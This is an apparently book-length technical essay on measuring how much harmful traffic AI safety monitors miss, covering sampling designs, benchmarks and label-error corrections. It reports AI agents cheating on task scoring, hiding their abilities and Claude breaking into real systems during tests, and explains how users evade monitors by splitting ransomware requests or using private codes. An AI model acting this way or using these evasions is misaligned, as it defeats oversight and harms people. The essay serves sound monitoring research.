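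A separate miss rate for each level avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues do something close to this for their monitor, in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying and gives it a priority for human review. At a 1% false alarm rate, it missed 22% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 6% of the high-priority ones. Both figures leave out any harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

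### What a written policy leaves out

Policy writers can only write rules for harms they have thought of. If people find a new way to cause harm, reviewers who follow the policy will label it harmless, and the monitor's measured miss rate will not change. Estimating the amount of unforeseen harm requires separate methods.

A policy can also fail to cover harm that someone assembles from harmless parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. A user who knows how the program fits together can ask for its functions one at a time, in separate conversations. Each function may be ordinary code with legitimate uses. Reviewers would correctly label every request harmless, so an evaluator counting messages or conversations would record no misses, even though the user ended up with ransomware.

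Counting by account would help if one account made all the requests and a reviewer read them together, but not if the user spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

### The argument that filtering by meaning is undecidable

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that any monitor that filters by meaning will sometimes fail. They start with programs, because language models read and write code. Suppose a company forbids programs that wipe the user's disk, and a monitor could always tell from the code whether a program would do so. Take any program that leaves the disk alone, and add a final line that wipes it. The new program wipes the disk only if the original program finishes. The monitor could therefore be used to determine whether the original program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

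Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. "Acts as malware" is such a property, so no algorithm can correctly classify every program as malware or not.

They concede that this does not technically apply to real services. The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory, whereas real computers have limited memory and real messages have a maximum length. They therefore offer another argument, which works for outputs of limited length:

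1. A user can ask a model to write its answer in a code that the user knows how to reverse. For that user, a forbidden text in code is as harmful as the plain text, so the policy should forbid both.
2. For any permitted text, there is some code that turns a forbidden text into it.
3. A monitor that sees only the output, and does not know which codes the user knows, therefore cannot rule out that a permitted text is really a forbidden one. To be consistent, the company has to forbid every output or none.

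This argument assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation, which Glukhov and colleagues admit may not hold for existing models without added tools. The argument also covers only outputs, whereas a monitor that reads the whole conversation may see the user explaining the code.

What follows for the miss rate? Less than the word "undecidable" suggests. Both arguments concern the worst case: for any monitor there are some texts that it cannot classify reliably. A miss rate is an average over the harmful items that people actually send:

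$$m = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\text{pass}(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of all harmful items that consist of text $x$, and $\text{pass}(x)$ is 1 if the monitor passes that text and 0 if it flags it. A monitor could be wrong about infinitely many possible programs and still miss only one harmful item in a thousand, if people rarely send those programs. The evaluator also needs labels only for the items in a sample, not a procedure that works for every possible text.

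The arguments do undermine any attempt to prove that a useful monitor misses nothing, as an engineer can prove for a range check. A monitor that flags everything misses nothing, but nobody could use it. The arguments also point to two weaknesses in an estimated average. First, if a coded message fools the judge as well as the monitor, it is never counted as harmful. Second, $p(x)$ can change, because an attacker who discovers a text that the monitor passes can send it as often as they like.

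### How the list of harms moves the score

An evaluator who cannot label real traffic may use a benchmark, a ready-made set of labeled items. Three recent benchmarks included results for Llama Guard 4, a monitor from Meta that anyone can download.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduces BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plainly worded prompts at three levels (benign, borderline and harmful) and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The harms fall into 11 categories, with about thirty harmful prompts in each. A prompt counted as harmful only if every human reviewer agreed.

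*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They then had language models write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that obeyed it, more than 100,000 in total, and tested 19 monitors on them.

Harsh and colleagues pooled four existing datasets and sorted the harms into eight categories. They left out prompts about cybercrime because the framework they followed classifies it as a security issue rather than a safety issue.

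Llama Guard 4's miss rates differed widely between the three benchmarks and within each of them:

| Benchmark | Lowest miss rate | Highest miss rate | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BELLS, plain prompts | 13% (fraud and deception) | 57% (privacy) | 37% |
| PolyGuard | 24% (cybersecurity) | 97% (EU data-protection law) | 60% |
| Four pooled datasets | 19% (suicide and self-harm) | 88% (profanity) | 67% |

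(The overall figures for BELLS and PolyGuard are simple averages of the published results for each category or domain.)

Some of these misses are probably disagreements about policy. Meta built Llama Guard 4 to flag 14 kinds of hazard, and a company that allows swearing would not want it to flag profanity. Some of GPT-4's misses may also be policy disagreements. Mariaccia and colleagues asked it only whether each prompt was harmful or benign. It caught every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 30% of those in a category called "expert advice". GPT-4 probably understood the other 70%. Its miss rate is 15% when averaged equally over all 11 categories, and 10% without "expert advice".

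A pooled miss rate depends on how many prompts each dataset supplies, as well as on which datasets are included. In the pooled datasets, Llama Guard 4 missed 8% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench, 7% from StrongREJECT, 37% from BeaverTails and 78% from RealToxicityPrompts. Its overall miss rate was 67% because RealToxicityPrompts supplied 73% of the harmful prompts, and it would be 32% if each dataset counted equally. The RealToxicityPrompts labels are also questionable. Harsh and colleagues averaged the toxicity of each prompt with that of the text that followed it, but they tested the monitors on the prompts alone, so some "misses" may concern text that the monitor was not given.

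If $s_k$ is the share of harm that belongs to kind $k$, and $m_k$ is the monitor's miss rate on that kind, then the overall miss rate is

$$m = \sum_k s_k m_k$$

This is the same calculation as diagnostic coverage, with shares of harm in place of failure rates. A benchmark's builders determine the shares, and any kind of harm they leave out has a share of zero. The benchmark's miss rate therefore applies only to the kinds of harm it includes, in the proportions it includes them. To apply it to a real service, an evaluator would need the service's own shares and would have to assume that the benchmark's examples of each kind of harm are about as hard to catch as real ones.

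That assumption is often doubtful, since benchmark builders tend to choose clear cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, tested 33 monitors on 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. The best monitors caught 93–96%, and specialized monitors matched general-purpose models, which had outperformed them in BELLS. But BELLS-O deliberately excludes borderline content, and its categories differ from those of BELLS ("expert advice" is no longer one of them). Some of the apparent progress may come from those changes. A company whose users mostly send borderline requests should expect a miss rate above the 4–7% of the best monitors in this test.

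*AprielGuard* (2025), a report on another monitor, calls detailed comparisons by category unreliable because datasets and monitors define their categories in incompatible ways. It therefore compares monitors only on whether they detect a safety risk or an attack.

### Narrow and broad policies

A narrow policy might forbid only help with making nerve agents. Reviewers can learn it quickly and will agree on most items, and experts can write test cases that cover much of what it forbids. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that concrete categories are easier to measure. Their benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where more depends on context. (They call this part of their analysis exploratory.)

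However, a narrow policy excludes most harm. A company's monitor could have a miss rate of 1% on nerve agents and still let through a lot of fraud, and the public might assume the 1% applies to all harm. Fewer cases also count as harm under a narrow policy, so an evaluator has to search more traffic to find enough real examples.

Broad policies, such as a rule against anything that could seriously hurt someone, can cover harms that nobody has listed. Zhang and colleagues' monitor judges whether a conversation is potentially harmful in general, and since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. An evaluator using only the other monitors' policies might never have counted that misuse as missed. But two careful reviewers can apply a broad rule differently, in which case the miss rate depends heavily on who labelled the sample.

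A company can publish a separate miss rate for each narrow policy, where the number has a fairly clear meaning, and also run a broad monitor, mainly to find harms that need their own policy. Each new policy will probably make the company's record look worse at first, because conversations that used to count as harmless now count as misses.

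## Sampling the traffic the monitor let through

Everything a monitor misses is in the traffic it passed, which normally nobody reads. To estimate the miss rate, an evaluator has to read a sample of it. The procedure is simple, but when harm is rare the sample has to be enormous, so most refinements direct reviewers toward the passed items most likely to be harmful. They save a lot of work if the evaluator can guess roughly where the misses are. (Assume for now that reviewers label every item correctly.)

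### Why flagged items are not enough

In the imaginary chat service, the monitor flags 10,899 conversations a day, and reviewers find that 900 of them are harmful. The miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 9,989,101 passed conversations are harmless, to 99.99%, if they are all harmful. The flagged conversations would be the same in either case, so analyzing them cannot reveal the miss rate.

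Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved a general version of this for any filter that selects items from a large collection. If a method uses labels on the selected items only, and its upper limit on the misses is correct 95% of the time whatever the unselected items contain, then at least 95% of the time that limit must be high enough to allow for every unselected item being relevant. This holds even with unlimited unlabeled data.

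User complaints don't reveal all the harm a monitor misses. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that some people who see harmful content don't report it because they were looking for it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud and gets it has no reason to complain.

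### From a sample to a miss rate

The evaluator needs a probability sample, one in which every item has a known, non-zero chance of being drawn. In the simplest version, all passed items have the same chance:

1. Fix the monitor, the harm policy and the period, and count the passed items. Leave out items that skip the monitor, unless the company wants a miss rate for the whole system.
2. Draw one random sample from the passed items and another from the flagged items.
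3. Shuffle the two together before reviewers label them. Reviewers who know that they are reading passed traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, may judge borderline items differently.
4. Divide the number of harmful items in the passed sample by the size of that sample. This is the estimated elusion rate, $\hat e$.
5. Estimate $H$, the number of harmful items among all the flagged ones, from the flagged sample.

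If $N$ is the number of passed items, the estimated number of misses is $N\hat e$, and the estimated miss rate is

$$\hat m = \frac{N\hat e}{N\hat e + H}$$

$H$ is easy to estimate. In the imaginary service, about one in twelve flagged conversations is harmful, so labeling a thousand of them is enough to estimate $H$ to within about 20%.

To get an upper limit on the miss rate, the evaluator combines an upper limit on the elusion rate with a lower limit on $H$. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a collection of 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000. Reviewers read 300 of the other 70,000 and find nothing relevant, which limits the misses to 853. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones, so the filter found at least 4,983. The miss rate is therefore at most 853 / (853 +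 4,983), or about 15%. A single relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit to about 20%. Such small samples are useful here only because about 6% of the sentences are relevant.

If developers use the labels to improve the monitor, they need a fresh sample to measure the improved version. The evaluator should also wait for slow verdicts. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. Liu warns that violations may take longer to verify than harmless videos. If they do, a rate computed before those verdicts arrive will be too low.

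### What a clean sample allows

Most random samples of passed traffic will contain no harm at all. If the elusion rate is $e$, the chance that $n$ random items are all harmless is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $e$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The engineer's test with 300 injected faults used the same arithmetic, but every item in that test was a fault, so the result put an upper bound on the miss rate itself. Finding no harm in a sample of 300 passed conversations puts an upper bound of 1% on the elusion rate only. At the imaginary service, the monitor could still be missing up to about 100,000 harmful conversations a day, which is 1% of the traffic it passes.

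A clean sample of 5,000 limits the elusion rate to 0.06%. That still allows about 6,000 misses a day, and with 900 catches the miss rate could be as high as 87%. Larger clean samples give lower limits, but the monitor's true miss rate is 10%, so they are also less likely to be clean:

| Size of clean sample | Upper limit on misses per day | Upper limit on miss rate | Chance that such a sample is clean |
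|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,000 | 87% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 600 | 40% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 25% | 37% |
| 300,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |

If a sample of 5,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the estimated miss rate is zero. If it contains one, that scales up to an estimated 1,998 misses and a miss rate of 69%. With two, the estimate is 82%. No sample of this size can give an estimate near the true 10%.

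The random error in a count of $k$ misses is about $\sqrt{k}$, so an evaluator who wants to be within 20% of the true elusion rate, with 95% confidence, needs to find about 96 misses. (Liu uses the round figure of 100.) At one miss per 100,000 passed conversations, that takes about 9.6 million labels, or 160,000 hours of review at a minute each. An evaluator who cared about only a single day would need about 4.9 million labels, half of that day's passed traffic.

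Spreading the work out is more realistic. If the company read 5,000 passed conversations a day for a year, it would find about 18 harmful ones and could estimate the miss rate at between roughly 6% and 15%. But by then it would probably have changed the monitor several times, so the estimate would be an average over all the versions.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers call their version of this check an elusion test, and Favro describes it as standard practice. The sample also covers documents that a party's reviewers judged irrelevant, and the party hands over any relevant documents it finds. The parties may agree to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. A 2% benchmark would be useless for a harm monitor, because the imaginary service would meet it even with the monitor switched off.

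An older method, the control set, measures a search against a random sample of the whole collection. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that when relevant documents are rare, a control set has to be burdensomely large to give useful estimates of recall. This is one reason elusion tests are replacing control sets.

Elusion samples usually contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents. The upper figure comes from a calculation that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes the resulting "odd fixation" on that number. For the imaginary service, 2 percentage points of the passed traffic is about 200,000 conversations, but the monitor misses only 100. Grossman and Cormack complain that people quote such margins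 of error as if they also applied to recall.

In the Illinois case, the sample missed all 28 documents that the extra search term found. Favro blamed the huge number of irrelevant documents in the pool, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. A random sample of 2,397 documents out of about 590,000 had only an 11% chance of including any of the 28, so even a perfectly conducted test could have missed them all.

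Checking only the unselected documents can also make a search look better than it is. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling the documents coded as relevant as well. The equivalent for a monitor is to recheck a sample of its catches. If a third of the 900 catches were harmless, the miss rate would be 14% instead of 10%.

### Reading suspicious items more often

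An evaluator can find more misses per label by scoring each passed item by how likely it is to be harmful, then sampling the high-scoring items more heavily. The score can come from a separate classifier or from the monitor itself, since some passed items fall just below its threshold for flagging.

Stratified sampling sorts the items into groups by score, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ passed items, and reviewers find $k_h$ harmful items among the $n_h$ they read from it, then

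$$\hat e = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. A bad score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. For a fixed number of labels, the noise is lowest when $n_h$ is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}$, where $e_h$ is the elusion rate in stratum $h$. Evaluators don't know these rates beforehand, so they estimate them from a small pilot sample.

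Suppose that the 100,000 highest-scoring passed conversations in the imaginary service contain 90 of the 100 misses, and the other 9,889,101 contain the remaining 10. The evaluator could estimate the total to within roughly 20% by reading all of the top stratum and a sample of about 950,000 conversations from the rest. This would take just over a million labels instead of 9.6 million, but nine-tenths of them would be spent on the stratum that contains only ten misses.

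Score-weighted sampling dispenses with the groups and gives each item $i$ its own probability $q_i$ of being chosen on each draw. Reviewers label $n$ draws, with $y_i = 1$ for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and the evaluator divides each find by its probability:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{N q_i}$$

An item drawn at ten times the average rate counts for a tenth as much. Liu shows that the best sampling rate $q_i$ is proportional to the square root of the chance that the item is harmful, so a video 100 times as likely to break the rules should be drawn 10 times as often. At YouTube, combining weighting with strata more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

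### The Digital Services Act and "accuracy"

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) proposes meeting this requirement with stratified estimates of recall. It argues that platforms should report both precision (the share of removed items that break the rules) and recall, because they could otherwise choose whichever measure made them look best.

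They illustrate the problem with a filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human annotators had labeled toxic. The filter treated nearly 95% of all comments correctly (its accuracy) but removed only 33% of the toxic ones (its recall). Removing nothing would have been about 94% accurate. In the imaginary chat service, the monitor is 99.90% accurate, and switching it off would raise accuracy to 99.99%, because its false alarms outnumber its catches.

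Wei and colleagues then turned to the comments the filter had left up, 4.1% of which were toxic, and tested how many labels they would need to estimate that share to within 20%. A language model trained on other comments supplied the scores. The best stratified designs needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling, while the worst saved none. Wei and colleagues recommend using strata of equal size and a pilot sample to decide how many labels each stratum gets.

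They also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using 400 labels in each. Stratifying would have saved between 15% and 42% of the labels needed for a 20% margin of error. Moderators had removed at most about 10% of the attacks on r/politics and 84% of those on r/legaladvice. Both figures are upper limits because they count every removed comment as an attack. They also include removals by humans as well as by software.

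The savings may not apply to harms much rarer than the personal attacks in those communities, which made up between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments. With simple random sampling, a 20% margin requires 865 labels when one item in 10 is harmful and 95,941 when it is one in 1,000. At one in 100,000, a pilot of 50 labels per stratum would almost certainly find no harmful items in any stratum, so the evaluator would have no evidence about where to look.

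### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has run a score-weighted sample every day for over a year. It measures the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy, so an item seen a million times counts for more than one seen twice. Dobi and colleagues give each item $j$ the weight

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \varepsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views that day, $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive floor. The chance of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The floor ensures that even an item with a score of zero has some chance. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

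If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing item $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i\,y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}$$

An evaluator could apply this to the conversations a chat monitor passed, setting every $C_i$ to 1, to get the elusion rate.

In three policy areas, this method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. A language model labels the samples, which typically contain 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy. Pinterest's system can process over a million items a day, so 9.6 million labels would take only about ten days. Evaluators also have to correct for labeling errors, because if the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, the imaginary service would get a hundred false positives for every true positive.

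Uneven weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, a measure from the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad a_i = \frac{C_i}{p_i}$$

If all the $a_i$ are equal, the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. Suppose an evaluator of the imaginary service labels 19,900 of the top 100,000 conversations and 100 of the rest. Those 20,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 102.

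Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect of weighting a sample too heavily toward high scores. Weighting by the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with ignoring the score. When they raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the actual size, and a few violations with extreme weights dominated each estimate.

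Pinterest also simulated a score that had become worse at recognizing violations. The estimates stayed right on average, but the interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, because it depends on the weights, not on how many violations the sample contains. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations it finds.

### When the score shares the monitor's blind spot

All these savings depend on a score that is high for most misses. The monitor's own score is a poor guide to harm that the monitor does not recognize. A second classifier may have trouble with the same items, which is the covariance that prevents engineers from multiplying the failure rates of two channels. Any classifier that looked for words about suicide would probably give low scores to the conversations that Ash's user wrote in a private code.

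Suppose a second chat service is identical to the first except that users send another 900 harmful conversations a day in codes that neither the monitor nor the scoring model can decode. The monitor lets all 900 through, and the scoring model gives them low scores. The second service has 1,000 misses a day and a miss rate of 53%, compared with 10% for the first.

An evaluator at each service reads 10,000 conversations from the top stratum and 10,000 from the rest. Each find in the top stratum stands for 10 misses, and each find in the rest stands for 989. Suppose that both evaluators find nine harmful conversations in the top stratum, which is the expected number. Their results then depend on the low-scoring conversations:

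| Finds among 10,000 low-scoring conversations | Estimated miss rate | Chance at first service | Chance at second service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 99% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 1% | 37% |
| 2 | 70% | under 0.01% | 17% |

So 40% of the time, the evaluator at the second service gets the same result as the one at the first and reports a miss rate of 9%. The usual confidence interval then runs from about 4% to 14%, although the true rate is 53%, because the formula assigns no uncertainty to the low stratum when the sample from it contains no finds. Liu found the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 samples, where the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group happened to contain no violations. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty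 at the self-driving company Waymo, where the events are rare and the sampling is complex.

A single find in the low stratum dominates the result. In this example, it moves the estimate from 9% to 55%, and whether the conversation counts as harmful may be a close call. With only 100 labels in that stratum, one find would have represented 98,891 misses and put the miss rate at 99%. Pinterest's system looks for estimates that depend on a few such items. If an estimate rises enough to trigger an alert, the team relabels the sample and sends the most influential finds to experts. This is a sensible way to catch false finds, but rechecking finds without also rechecking items labeled harmless tends to push the estimate down.

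Applying the rule of three to the low stratum gives a more defensible upper limit. Even with no misses found in 10,000 labeled conversations, that stratum could contain about 2,970. Adding the 90 estimated in the top stratum, the miss rate could be as high as 77%. If a simple random sample of 20,000 passed conversations had turned up no misses, the limit would have been 62%. Using the score raised the guaranteed limit because it moved half the labels out of the low stratum, where an unrecognized kind of harm would be.

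Even a better sampling scheme needs many labels if its guarantee must hold wherever the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved a minimum number for any such method, including one that chooses each item based on the labels so far. To show with 95% confidence that the imaginary service has fewer than 100 misses a day, an evaluator using simple random sampling must label about 295,000 items and find no misses. Any other method that succeeds at least half the time when the monitor misses nothing needs at least 45,000 labels on average. A score that correctly predicts where the misses are can make an estimate much more precise, but the guarantee must also hold when the score is wrong.

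Evaluators can limit how much a single low-scoring find affects the estimate. Liu recommends drawing a fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, at random without regard to the score. With a share of 10%, no find can count more than ten times as much as it would in a simple random sample. Pinterest recommends a floor below the lowest observed score, which keeps every item eligible but does little to limit the weight of a low-scoring find.

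The worst design gives low-scoring items no chance of being sampled. The 15% miss rate in the audit of Ash came from such a design, whereas the random sample indicated about 40%. Reweighting could not have corrected the lower figure, because the sample contained no low-scoring items to weight. Evaluators can also create this problem by accident. Liu warns that if past samples contained no violations in a score range, a simple calculation will set the sampling rate for that range to zero, and it will never be sampled again. Meanwhile, people who want to avoid detection may shift toward the kind of content that gets low scores.

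If reviewers find a conversation in a private code in the low stratum, they can also search the passed traffic for others like it, as the lawyers in Illinois did with an extra search term. The results do not belong in the weighted estimate, because they are not part of the random sample, but they do set a minimum for the amount of harm the monitor missed. If the search at the second service turned up all 900 coded conversations, the evaluator would know without a statistical estimate that the monitor had missed at least half the harm.

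## Correcting for wrong and disputed labels

The calculations so far have assumed that the judge, the person or model whose label counts as the truth, is always right. But judges sometimes misread a clear policy. Sometimes the policy is unclear, and careful people read it differently. A judge may also miss the same harms as the monitor, so those misses are never counted. An evaluator can correct for misreadings with arithmetic, given good enough measurements of how often they happen. This correction cannot settle disputes about what the policy means or account for harms that both the judge and the monitor miss.

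### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

Suppose a language model labels all 9,989,101 conversations that the imaginary chat service's monitor passes in a day, 100 of which are harmful. The model recognizes 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. That gives 90 real misses and 9,989 false ones, so about 99 in every 100 apparent misses are false. Counting them all as real would give an estimated miss rate of 92%, when the true rate is 10%.

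The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. Write $e$ for the true elusion rate, $r$ for the share of harmful passed items that the judge recognizes, and $a$ for the share of harmless passed items that it labels harmful. The apparent elusion rate $e^*$ is then

$$e^* = r e + a(1-e)$$

and solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{e^* - a}{r - a}$$

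Subtracting $a$ removes the spurious misses, and dividing by $r - a$ corrects for the real misses the judge overlooked. With the true values of $r$ and $a$, the example gives exactly 100 misses.

The trouble is that the subtraction takes one number from another that is almost the same size, so a tiny error in $a$ ruins the result:

| Assumed false alarm rate of the judge | Corrected number of misses | Estimated miss rate |
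|---|---|---|
| 0.099% | 211 | 19% |
| 0.100% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.101% | −11 | impossible |

To estimate the number of misses to within 20, the evaluator would have to know the judge's false alarm rate to within 0.00018 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take about 1.2 billion correctly labeled harmless conversations, or 120 days of the service's traffic. Even if the evaluator knew the rate exactly, the estimate for a single day would still be too imprecise, because the number of spurious misses would vary by chance by about 200 in either direction.

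An error in $r$ matters much less. If the judge recognized 90% of harm but an evaluator believed it recognized 95%, the evaluator would estimate 95 misses instead of 100. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's model judge mainly to avoid false alarms, while keeping its recall above a minimum. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violations. They estimate $r$ and $a$ on a random part of the sample they use for the main estimate, because a judge's error rates can be quite different on a convenient test set.

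Published estimates of how often rare kinds of conversation occur have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A system with a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce that figure even if there were no such messages. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for its system, though it warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

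When harm is common, the correction works well. The medical site epocrates describes a classifier for mental-health content in public chatbot conversations. On 370 conversations coded by humans, it recognized 87% of the relevant ones and wrongly labeled 5% of the others as relevant. Two-thirds of its positive labels were right, which implies that about 10% of the conversations were relevant. The classifier would have labeled about 14% as relevant, and the formula corrects this to 10%. If only 1% of conversations had been relevant, 15% of its positive labels would have been right.

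This difference also limits a conclusion in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which tested models that look for misbehavior in records of AI agents' work. At a 5% false alarm rate on acceptable records, the strongest models caught nearly all the agents that had cheated on a task's scoring and about 80% of those that had hidden their abilities. Hall and Thompson think such auditors are unsuitable for catching every case but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. That seems right where misbehavior is fairly common. But if one record in a thousand were bad, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every bad record.

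### Having people reread what the judge finds

Most evaluators will do better to have people reread every conversation that the model judge labels harmful. At the imaginary service, this means rereading 10,079 conversations, which takes 168 hours at a minute each, compared with 160,000 hours for simple random sampling. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 90 misses, and dividing by the judge's 90% recall gives an estimate of 100 misses in total.

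But if they wrongly confirm just 1% of the judge's false alarms, about 100 false alarms are counted as misses and the estimated miss rate rises to 19%. The actual error rate may be higher than 1%, because Dobi and colleagues found that their judge's false positives are rarely harmless content and are typically close to the policy line, where people also make the most mistakes. It is therefore worth having two or three experts read each confirmed find.

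A second stage can also discard real problems. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on its monitoring of Claude's work inside the company, where an automated second stage filters the first stage's flags before people see them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on those figures, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the filter cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz considers this tolerable if the losses are random, since enough problems would still reach a person. It would be much more serious if the filter predictably discarded the same kinds of problem.

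The evaluator still needs to know the judge's recall, which can't be learned by rereading the conversations it flagged, because the harmful ones it missed are not among them. One way to check recall is to see whether the judge finds harms that the company already knows about. Anthropic already knew of four incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests when it searched its records for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

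Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence for a recall figure. The 95% interval still includes miss rates of up to 60%, and people who already know of four incidents will tend to build a search that finds them. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, which Anthropic found only while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The alternative is to have people read a random sample of what the judge labeled harmless. As with sampling the low-scoring traffic, there could still be up to about 3,000 misses even if they find no harm in a sample of 10,000.

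### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge without separate estimates of $r$ and $a$. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The judge labels all $N$ passed conversations, and people also label a random sample of $n$ of them. If $\hat y$ is the judge's label and $y$ is the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

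The first term is the judge's raw figure. The second is the average gap between the human labels and the judge's, which cancels the judge's bias. If the human labels are right, the estimate is correct on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

The estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. On the flagged traffic, where one conversation in twelve is harmful, a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would disagree with the humans about 2% of the time. The evaluator could then estimate the number of catches with roughly a quarter of the human labels it would otherwise need.

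On the passed traffic, the same method makes the random error about ten times as large as with human labels alone, because the judge with the 0.1% false alarm rate disagrees with the humans on about one conversation in 1,000, while the humans find harm in only one in 100,000. Refined versions of the method prevent this by giving an unreliable judge less weight, but then the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by less than 1%. A judge generally helps here only if its false alarms are rarer than the harm it correctly finds.

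### When reviewers disagree about what the policy means

All these corrections need a right answer to count errors against. If a user jokes about an overdose, two experienced reviewers may disagree about whether the joke is a sign of risk, and the policy may not settle it.

OpenAI measured how often clinicians agree with one another. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's responses in serious mental-health situations, and agreement between them on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. (Whether the conversation itself showed a risk is a different question, and clinicians might agree on it more or less often.)

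Raw agreement looks better than it is because people who label at random also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.48 if the clinicians call half of the responses undesirable, but only 0.19 if they call a fifth undesirable. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair". For harm as rare as one conversation in 10,000, raw agreement is almost useless as a measure of reliability, since two reviewers who labeled everything harmless would agree every time.

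Better training may not remove the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that expert judgments, suitably combined, yield valid ground truth for mental-health AI. Three certified psychiatrists independently rated chatbot responses using a calibrated rubric. Their ratings were unreliable despite their similar training and shared instructions.

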